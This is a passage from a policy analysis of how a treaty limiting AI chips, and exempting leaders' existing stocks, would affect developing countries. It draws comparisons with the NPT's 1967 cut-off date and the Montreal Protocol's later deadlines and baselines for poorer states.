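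Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the 2023 count with nine companies that hold about 70% of the cloud market. They asked where the chips were, who owned the data centers and who had designed the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. South Africa was the only African country among the 33, and Brazil was the only South American one. The 2023 count had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Cloud companies may have retired those chips, or the researchers may have counted differently.

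The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the figures by operator, which look very different from the figures by location.

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European companies) |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

The figure is zero because the researchers surveyed only American, Chinese and European companies, though local providers elsewhere also own some chips. Europe's baseline would depend heavily on whether chips were recorded by owner or by location. The EU hosts slightly more AI cloud regions than the United States, but European companies run fewer than 5% of the total. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a separate review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, found that American companies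 operate 48% of them by investment value.

The Oxford method counts places and chip types, so a region with 500 chips counts as much as one with 50,000. The United States has a fifth of the regions in the table but about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing, by the Carnegie estimate. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed also thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, so the real gap is probably wider than the count suggests. The method also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers, such as Finland's LUMI, which has 11,912 GPUs. Including those wouldn't raise poor countries' share much. The World Bank found that high-income countries hosted 97% of the capacity of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers in June 2025, though China has largely stopped submitting its best machines to that list.

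No newer census seems to have appeared. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the Oxford method and describes plans to automate it, which could eventually give negotiators a regular count of locations, but not of chips.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues considered two explanations for why the chips had gathered in the United States. New chips may reach American data centers first and spread later. Or cloud companies may have put their best chips near the first developers of large models, and developers elsewhere found it easy to send their work there. If chips are slow to spread, a freeze would stop latecomers from getting them. If scale and habit keep the chips in America, much of the gap would last without any treaty, and an exemption would add less to it. The later count doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't know how many chips each region had.

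### The New Delhi declaration

India made wider access to computing one of the seven themes of its summit. India's National e-Governance Division reports that officials and philanthropists at one session discussed using outside funding, new institutions and cooperation among developing countries to make advanced computing affordable for the Global South.

Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the final declaration, which recognises "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The signatories also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for promoting such access. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without promising to follow it. Nobody committed to supply chips or computing time.

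The United States, China and Russia all signed the declaration, which was easy because they gave up nothing by signing. The declaration doesn't mention a limit on chips or an exemption for existing ones, so it isn't evidence of how any signatory would vote on either.

### The Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Geneva dialogue in August 2025. Its mandate includes building "capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, promoted the dialogue as a forum where every government would have an equal seat, to correct rules that countries with advanced AI industries had mostly written for themselves.

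Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's dialogue on AI governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A chip treaty that offered only safety would therefore offer something that governments, as a group, ranked below capacity-building.

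The meeting produced no agreement, but its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary identifying four points on which views were starting to converge. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one was that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI, and that closing them takes investment and access to technology. None of the four concerned a limit on chips. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

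Before the Geneva meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (South Asian Herald, 2026). If the fund spent all $3 billion on chips at the recent average of $17,000 per H100-equivalent, it could buy about 176,000 of them, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity. Those chips would have a little over half the computing power of xAI's Colossus 1. The $3 billion is less than half a percent of what the biggest American technology companies were due to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

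Participants also proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing forums on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says this couldn't counter American and Chinese dominance but could help other countries agree on common safety standards and bargain together. For a chip treaty, bargaining together might matter more than the fund, since a bloc of a hundred states is harder to ignore than a single state.

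### India

India wants more chips at home and cheap access to them. At the summit's leaders' session, it presented its pool of 38,000 GPUs and shared datasets as a model for other countries, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*. India's Permanent Mission to the UN has promoted the programme behind the pool, the IndiaAI Mission, as a source of affordable computing. Most of these GPUs belong to private Indian cloud companies, and the government pays part of the rent for start-ups and researchers. The programme therefore responds to a demand for fair rental terms by building up Indian companies that own chips.

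Two officials working on the programme described the larger aim in an opinion article, arguing that wider access to computing would let developing nations go from being "AI takers" to "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. In Geneva, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, stressed human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026). India presumably sees no conflict between those principles and a bigger stock of chips.

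Suppose a treaty set every party's limit at 110% of its baseline, and India's baseline were only the 38,000 GPUs. India could add 3,800, while a hyperscaler with 5 million H100-equivalents could add 500,000. India's real baseline would be higher because private companies own other chips, but the rule would still favour whoever had built early. India would probably resist such a rule, since it stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divided states by what they held on a cut-off date.

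### African states

African governments have asked for their own computing infrastructure and the money to pay for it. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they backed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence that proposed a $60 billion fund and computing infrastructure on the continent. The $60 billion is a target and would cover much more than chips, but a tenth of it would buy about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the recent average price.

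According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), African participants in a dialogue earlier that year rejected "passive dependency", called inclusion existential and stressed sovereignty and self-determination. Not all of them were government officials, so the Kigali declaration is the better guide to what states want.

Division makes it harder for African states to get what they have asked for. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that fragmentation worsens the continent's already weak position in the AI industry, and it describes the UN dialogue as a chance to address that. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Nigeria and South Africa did not.

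Private investors have started to fund data centers on a small scale. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes a $500 million project, led by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, to build five data centers in Africa. Even if all the money were spent on chips, it would buy fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

A limit of 110% of existing holdings would be worse for a state with no chips than for India, because it would allow that state none. Changing the baseline date would help only if the new date were far enough in the future for the state to buy some chips first. A flat limit of 200,000 chips per country would let most African states buy as many as they could afford for years. The African demand for ownership therefore conflicts much more with a limit based on existing holdings than with a generous flat limit that exempts the leaders.

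### Brazil and the BRICS statement

Brazil used its turn as chair of the BRICS group, which also includes Russia, India, China and South Africa, to ask for money, open technology and a larger role for the UN. In a statement issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders called on multilateral development banks to prioritise AI capacity in emerging economies and encouraged open-source AI, according to TechAfrica News' *A Seat at the Table* (2025). They also criticised the fragmentation of international rules and wanted the UN at the centre of those rules.

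An exemption that froze Brazil's stock would make open models less useful there, because Brazil would still need chips to run them.

Brazil is also buying hardware. TechRepublic reports that Brazil has pledged $4 billion for AI, and the country's national plan includes a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five fastest. A treaty that took effect before delivery could stop that purchase unless it exempted chips already ordered.

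Latin America played a larger part in Geneva than its share of chips would suggest. El Salvador co-chaired the dialogue, and Uruguay delivered the statement of the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a research and policy organisation that developing countries set up, sums up the demand for a vote by saying that "a handful of large economies alone" cannot decide how to govern AI. It also warns that developing countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own data.

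### Europe and other middle powers

European states have the money to build their own capacity, and they can pool it. In 2025 the EU announced that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU at the dialogue in Geneva. He welcomed it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members and called it "a unique moment" (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

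Europe's demands increasingly include ownership. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of rules on European ownership and location, which get stricter for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying*. A treaty that recorded chips by owner would give Europe another reason to prefer European companies.

Whether pooling chips helps under a treaty depends on the type of limit. With a flat limit of 200,000 chips per party, the 27 EU members could together hold 5.4 million if each counted as a party. If the EU counted as one party, it could fill no more than two gigafactories. If each party's limit were 110% of its baseline, pooling wouldn't raise the total, because the combined limit would still be 110% of the combined baseline. It would still let the members train larger models by putting their chips in one place.

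Smaller middle powers asked for different things. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, listed reliable infrastructure first among the building blocks a country needs to get people to use AI (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention*, 2026). A country can do that with rented chips. In New Delhi, Slovakia announced sovereign computing projects and a national supercomputer, while Kazakhstan invited foreign partners to use its low-cost computing, Digital Watch reports.

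Researchers disagree about how much of this capacity a middle power needs to own. Brookings (2026) favours "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies and spread them across several suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a country behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling every part of the technology. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* calls for a minimum of pooled computing as a fallback, since whoever controls the chips can ignore a customer's rules at critical moments. A chip freeze would strengthen the case for a fallback by making it harder for customers to leave a bad supplier.

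### China

China presents itself as a developing country, but its stock of chips is large enough to make it an incumbent. Its companies have about 1 million H100-equivalents, far fewer than the American total but far more than India or Brazil has. The Chinese government said in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions on the supply chain, clearly referring to American export controls.

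China has rejected proposals to slow AI development. That fits its demand for equal rights, since a slowdown at present holdings would leave it with about 5% of the world's capacity. The rejection also makes China an uncertain ally for states that want better treaty terms, because those states might accept a limit that left them room to grow, while China might prefer no limit.

Developing countries' interests could also diverge once negotiations began. Suppose a treaty let each of them add 20% to its baseline. China would gain 200,000 H100-equivalents, while India's pool of 38,000 GPUs would grow by 7,600. Most of the concession could therefore go to China, which needs it least. China has shown some flexibility elsewhere. In September 2025 it said it would stop seeking new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, although it still calls itself a developing country.

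### What an exemption would frustrate

Few governments have taken a public position on exempting existing chips, so the effects in the table are inferred from governments' wider demands.

| Demand | Who has pressed it | Likely effect of exempting the leaders' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | African states, India, Brazil, the EU | A freeze blocks it; a flat holding limit allows it, but only up to the limit |
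| Renting on fair terms | India and the New Delhi signatories | Still legal, but scarcity raises the price and the exempt owners receive it |
| Money and training | African states, BRICS, the UN secretary-general | Training is unaffected; money buys fewer chips, or none |
| A vote on the rules | BRICS, the South Centre, China | No direct effect, but the exemption fixes the starting shares first |

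Exempting only existing chips would most hurt states that want to own chips, and demand for ownership is growing quickly. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, found that governments announced more national AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The Middle East and East Asia accounted for more than 80% of the investment it tracked. A cut-off date a year or two away would therefore include some rich latecomers but leave out most of Africa and Latin America.

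A state's money buys much less computing if it can only rent chips. At $2 an hour, Guterres's $3 billion would rent about 171,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Buying roughly that number would give a country three to six years of use, though it would also have to pay for buildings and electricity. If a freeze pushed the rent to $3 an hour, the fund would cover only about 114,000 for a year. Negotiators could reduce this problem by guaranteeing latecomers a share of existing capacity at a fixed price, which would meet the demand for fair rental terms but not the demand for ownership.

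A vote gives a state the most influence before the treaty is signed. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the United States or China could veto any later attempt to shrink its own exemption.

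## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its cut-off date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gives each of five states a similar veto. It is the best-known treaty that classifies states by what they had achieved before a fixed date. It has been in force since 1970, which is long enough to test both arguments about exemptions.

### Five states and a date

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualified. Any other state that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material. The treaty doesn't require such checks in the five nuclear-weapon states (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation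 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

The treaty opened for signature 18 months after the cut-off date, so no state could rush to test a bomb and qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The date also determined which rivals had the same status under the treaty. China first tested a bomb in October 1964. A cut-off three years earlier would have put it in the same category as India, which it had defeated in a border war in 1962.

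This exemption is much broader than one for existing chips, because the five nuclear-weapon states may build as many new warheads as they like. An equivalent chip treaty would let the United States and China keep buying chips while limiting every other party to zero.

Latecomers can't qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel could join only by giving up their nuclear weapons, as South Africa did in 1991, and none of them has. A chip treaty with an old cut-off date could likewise keep out states that had built large stocks of chips after that date.

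### What the other states received

The treaty offers states without nuclear weapons two main things in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to helping with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiating in good faith on disarmament and an end to the nuclear arms race. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, described the bargain as a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a commitment by the states that had them "to eventually give them up", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2000).

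Article IV doesn't specify how much technology a state will get or who will pay for it, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. Governments saw the missing date as a problem before the treaty opened for signature. The Indian ambassador's secret *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (Husain, 1968) lists changes that other states had proposed or might propose. Romania wanted the parties to consider action if the nuclear powers took no specific step towards disarmament within five years. Burma wanted slow progress on disarmament to be a ground for withdrawal, and Spain wanted the treaty to last only 20 years.

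The final text contains none of these terms. It does allow review conferences every five years, and it required the parties to decide after 25 years whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

### Whether the exemption brought the holders in

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom joined at the start. They probably would not have signed a treaty that required them to disarm during the Cold War. But France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty would have let them keep every warhead. According to the IAEA, France and India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968. The exemption therefore wasn't enough to bring in every nuclear-armed state quickly.

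The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, is a useful comparison because it has no permanent exemption for existing arsenals. A nuclear-armed state can join before it has destroyed its weapons, but it must take them out of service at once. The parties later set a ten-year limit for destroying them. More than 70 states have joined, and none has nuclear weapons.

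All five recognised nuclear-weapon states eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their weapons, but none has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which would require them to eliminate theirs. The comparison is imperfect because the treaties date from different periods and the 2017 treaty also bans threatening to use nuclear weapons. It still supports the argument that holders won't give up something they consider essential to their security. It is weaker evidence about a treaty that would take only some of a state's chips, since neither nuclear treaty offers a partial cut.

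### India's refusal

India publicly said it refused to sign because the treaty was discriminatory. It complained that the treaty let existing arsenals grow, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper civilian nuclear work and imposed inspections only on states without weapons.

Husain was more candid in his note, calling the complaint about growing arsenals "purely tactical", since the treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more states. He also advised India not to propose amendments, because this might imply that it would sign if other states accepted them. IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study, argues that India used idealistic language to cover its national interests. It cites, among other factors, domestic pressure for nuclear weapons in response to China's tests.

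A better text might therefore not have won India's signature. Negotiators of a chip treaty could face the same problem with a state that complains about its baseline but mainly wants to keep its options open. Such a complaint could still be correct, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did give India's rival a right that it denied to India.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, then defended the tests in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised powers safer. He argued that India could have lived with an undeclared nuclear option until 1995, when the parties made the treaty permanent and so, in his view, legitimised the existing arsenals forever.

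In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their nuclear export rules, gave India an exemption. It let members sell India civilian nuclear fuel and reactors even though India hadn't put all its nuclear facilities under inspection. India agreed to open its civilian sites to inspectors and to continue its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons. The US Congress approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India the same year. The Stimson Center's *India and NPT after 50 years* (2018) describes a lively debate in Washington over whether India was being treated more leniently than other countries that had built the bomb.

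India had waited 34 years since its first test, and trade restrictions had slowed its civilian programme in the meantime, but it eventually got much of what Article IV offers without accepting the treaty's obligations in return. India could hold out for that because it was a large market with long-term strategic value to the United States. A small state outside a chip treaty would probably have less success.

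### An exemption without an end date

On 11 May 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. If they had instead extended it for another 25 years, states without nuclear weapons could have demanded more progress on disarmament before agreeing to renew it in 2020.

States without nuclear weapons did get promises in return for the treaty's permanent extension. The parties agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, pursue a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and work towards a Middle East free of them. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it still hasn't entered into force, and the other two goals remain unmet. Once the treaty was permanent, states without nuclear weapons could no longer use its renewal to press for these steps.

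Warhead counts give weaker support to the claim that the missing end date removed pressure to disarm. The global stock grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, while the 1995 decision was still ahead. It then fell, and kept falling after the extension. By January 2025 nine states had 12,241 warheads, according to estimates cited in The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. The end of the Cold War and bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow explain most of that fall.

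A fixed term would also have given states without weapons little leverage, because it would have applied to the whole treaty. Letting the treaty lapse would have freed their neighbours from its limits too. An end date for the exemption alone would put pressure on the exempt states without that risk, but every recognised nuclear power would have to approve such an amendment to the NPT.

The treaty has survived the extension that critics expected to destroy it. The Japan Times' *NPT facing uncertain future* (2000), a commentary from New Delhi, predicted that the extension would prove "the beginning of its end". The treaty had 191 parties in 2026, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to test nuclear weapons.

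### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the final dispute was over a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

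The negotiators had already weakened the section on disarmament. An early draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely, but a later draft left it out, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames those powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament as well as the war with Iran.

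The United States and China criticised each other's nuclear policies at the conference, but Flatoff and Kimball say the five powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The two countries with the most AI chips could cooperate in a similar way on a chip treaty, since both would want to protect their exemptions even if they agreed on little else.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their commitments if the nuclear powers neglected their own. The treaty still legally binds those other states, however, and the next review conference isn't until 2031.

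### Why states without weapons stayed

Many states have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it is unequal, because it also restrains their neighbours. Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons would both prefer to stay that way, but each would build a bomb if it thought the other was building one. A treaty with inspections reassures them both, even if the five recognised nuclear powers never disarm.

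In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Graham and Shaw (1998) say the treaty was extended in 1995 partly because of the belief that more nuclear powers would harm international security. Thomas Graham had led the American effort to win the extension, so he had reason to emphasise the shared benefit.

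The treaty is only one reason more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* cites Argentina and Brazil, which both gave up their nuclear weapon ambitions, but they had set up a joint inspection system in 1991, before either joined the treaty. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also reduced those countries' need for their own bombs.

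A chip treaty would give states less benefit from their neighbours' restraint. Brazil is much safer if Argentina has no nuclear weapons, but it gains little if Argentina has no AI chips. States that fear superintelligence would value restraint everywhere, but those that mainly want computing power for hospitals, businesses and universities would have much less reason to accept the leaders' exemption just to restrain their neighbours.

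### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a chip agreement based on another part of the NPT. Article III forbids parties to export nuclear material, or specialised equipment for producing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. Belfield would apply a similar rule to the most advanced AI chips. A new international agency would check whether a country regulated advanced AI safely, and only countries that passed could import the chips in large quantities.

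The system would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique identity and recorded each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start the registry. Later steps would add random audits and build security features into the chips. Members would then begin withholding chips from countries outside the system. Only a few countries would need to take part, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main stages of production.

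The agreement would have no cut-off date. A country that failed the checks could pass later, whereas India can never meet the NPT's 1967 cut-off. Members with large chip stocks would also have to follow the agency's rules, unlike the five nuclear powers. But Belfield doesn't propose limiting those stocks, so the leaders could keep adding to them. He acknowledges that critics may see the same unfair divide as in the NPT, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He also thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China.

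Belfield argues that the threat to withhold chips would work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations appear so quickly that a country relying on old chips soon falls behind. This is plausible while manufacturers keep improving chips and selling them to others. Under a freeze on new chips, nobody could buy better ones, so a country's existing stock would keep its value relative to other countries' stocks until it wore out. Latecomers can therefore take little reassurance from his argument if a treaty stops production but exempts the leaders' existing chips.

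### How chips differ from warheads

Unlike nuclear arsenals, which are an expense, AI chips earn their owners money. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $1.75 billion a year before costs. An incumbent that surrendered its chips would lose that income as well as strategic power, but if it kept them, it could use the income to compensate latecomers.

The civilian benefits of AI chips are harder to separate from the danger than those of nuclear technology. Japan renounced nuclear weapons and still built a large nuclear power industry. The same AI chips can train dangerous models and serve medical and business uses, so a country that gave them up would lose both.

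Chips also wear out within a few years, whereas governments can maintain warheads for decades. An exemption covering only the chips installed on a certain date would therefore shrink without further negotiation, unless owners could replace them. The NPT does not prevent the five powers from replacing old warheads with better ones.

A chip owner can rent out computing power without giving up the chips. The NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The closest equivalent to renting is a military alliance in which one state promises to use its weapons to defend another. Singh complained that such protection covered much of the world but left out Africa and southern Asia.

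Guaranteeing latecomers a set amount of rented capacity at a fixed price would avoid the vagueness of Article IV. But renting makes the treaty harder to enforce, because a country with no chips of its own could train a large model in someone else's data center. Inspectors would need to know who was using the chips as well as who owned them. For that reason, Belfield proposes requiring cloud companies to report large computing jobs.

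## Later deadlines for developing countries in ozone and climate treaties

The main ozone and climate treaties require states that polluted early to cut their pollution first, and give poorer states more time and sometimes money. Diplomats call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share a duty to act, but developing states can do less or act later. The nuclear treaty instead gives its best terms to the states that built weapons early.

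The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992 gives countries different responsibilities for two reasons: they have contributed differently to environmental damage, and developed countries have more money and technology to deal with it. Both reasons do not always apply to the same countries. In 1992, Russia had caused a great deal of damage but could pay for very little. The United States accepted that developed countries should lead, but stated for the record that it accepted neither legal liability for itself nor lighter responsibility for developing countries.

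For chips, ability to pay is the better reason, since a worn-out chip does little lasting harm. The declaration contains no numbers, but the Montreal Protocol had turned the idea into a formula five years earlier.

### The Montreal Protocol's per-person test

The Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages the ozone layer.

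The 1987 text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let a developing country delay each required cut by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay. Americans were using roughly 1.3 kilograms each.

For example, a country of 100 million people that used 5,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or 0.05 kilograms per person, could increase its use to 30,000 tonnes during the delay. Its baseline for later cuts was its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. If it averaged 12,000 tonnes in those years, it had to freeze its use at that level, more than twice its original use, in 1999. Developed countries had to measure their CFC cuts from 1986 levels.

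Developed countries later brought their deadline for ending CFCs forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, so they ended up with 14 extra years.

The Protocol also bans trade in these chemicals with states that don't join, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers. The parties can also restrict the trade of members that break the rules. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in one class of chemicals, the first time they had done this, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

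The Montreal Protocol limits newly produced chemicals and exempts those already inside machines, so nobody had to scrap a refrigerator. Developing countries must stop using hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs, by 2030. Until 2040, however, they may use an average of 2.5% of their baseline each year to service cooling equipment that existed on 1 January 2030. A chip treaty could similarly allow spare parts for exempt chips until a fixed date, although most of the chips would not last ten years.

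### What the Multilateral Fund paid for

In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing ones the extra cost of complying. If a factory has to replace a machine to stop using CFCs, for example, the Fund can pay for the new machine. China and India had refused to join the Protocol without financial help; China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Multilateral Fund has granted $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is on course to recover. Many of these chemicals also trap heat. A summary by IISD, a Canadian research institute, cites an estimate that the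 Protocol's original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

The payments are now shrinking. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set a record budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, including about $526 million in new contributions. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, only $360 million of it new, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Protocol's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to an earlier allAfrica report.

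Donors think those estimates are too high. At talks in July, Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States asked the panel to base costs on countries' actual use rather than the maximum they may use, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Suppose a country may use 100 tonnes, uses 80 and must soon stay below 90. An estimate based on its limit would include the cost of cutting 10 tonnes, while one based on its actual use would include no cuts. A generous baseline can therefore bring a country more money as well as more room to increase its use.

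### The Kigali formulas

Many users of HCFCs switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the Protocol to reduce HFCs as well. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment.

Each party's baseline is its average HFC use over three years plus a percentage of its older HCFC baseline, both measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The HCFC portion allows for equipment that had yet to switch from HCFCs to HFCs. The terms below come mainly from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*.

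| Parties | HFC years averaged | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% of baseline in 2019 | 15% in 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% in 2020 | 15% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% in 2024 | 20% in 2045 |
| Ten hot developing countries | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% in 2028 | 15% in 2047 |

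The ten hot countries include India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. They got the latest dates because some substitutes work less well in very high temperatures.

Suppose a developing country used HFCs equivalent to 60, 70 and 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and its HCFC baseline was 40 million tonnes. Its HFC baseline would be the three-year average of 70 million plus 65% of the HCFC baseline, or 26 million, for a total of 96 million. It could increase its use by 20% from the 2022 level before reaching the limit. If it added only 15% of its HCFC baseline, as most developed countries do, its HFC baseline would be 76 million, and its 2022 use would already exceed the limit.

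China's actual limit left similar room for growth. In *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wants faster cuts, puts China's 2023 consumption at 769 million tonnes, or 85% of its baseline. That implies a baseline of about 905 million tonnes, 18% above 2023 consumption. Even after the 10% cut due in 2029, China could use about 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023.

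A government can also set stricter limits at home. In 2023 Japan's treaty limit for HFCs was 64.4 million tonnes, but under its basic rules the industry ministry (METI) would let companies make and import only 44.5 million. METI's *2025年 HFCの製造数量、輸入割当の限度数量について* gives the treaty limit for 2025 as 42.9 million tonnes, which is 60% of Japan's baseline, so the baseline must be about 71.5 million.

### Later reference years and the rush to grow

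The choice of baseline years usually matters more than the added percentage. HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review of the amendment's first decade. Suppose a country used 50 million tonnes of HFCs in 2012, its use grew by 10% a year and its HCFC baseline was 40 million tonnes. Its HFC baseline would be about 56 million tonnes under the formula for most developed countries, 144 million under the formula for most developing countries and 199 million under the formula for hot countries. The later years account for 68 million of the 88 million difference between the first two figures, and the higher percentage accounts for the other 20 million.

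Later reference years help a country that is still growing, but they also give it an incentive to grow faster before its baseline is set. If a country in China's group used one extra tonne in each of the three reference years, its baseline rose by one tonne. It could then use an extra tonne a year through 2028, 0.9 tonnes a year through 2034, 0.7 through 2039 and 0.5 through 2044. In total, the three extra tonnes would allow it to use another 16.4 tonnes by the end of 2044.

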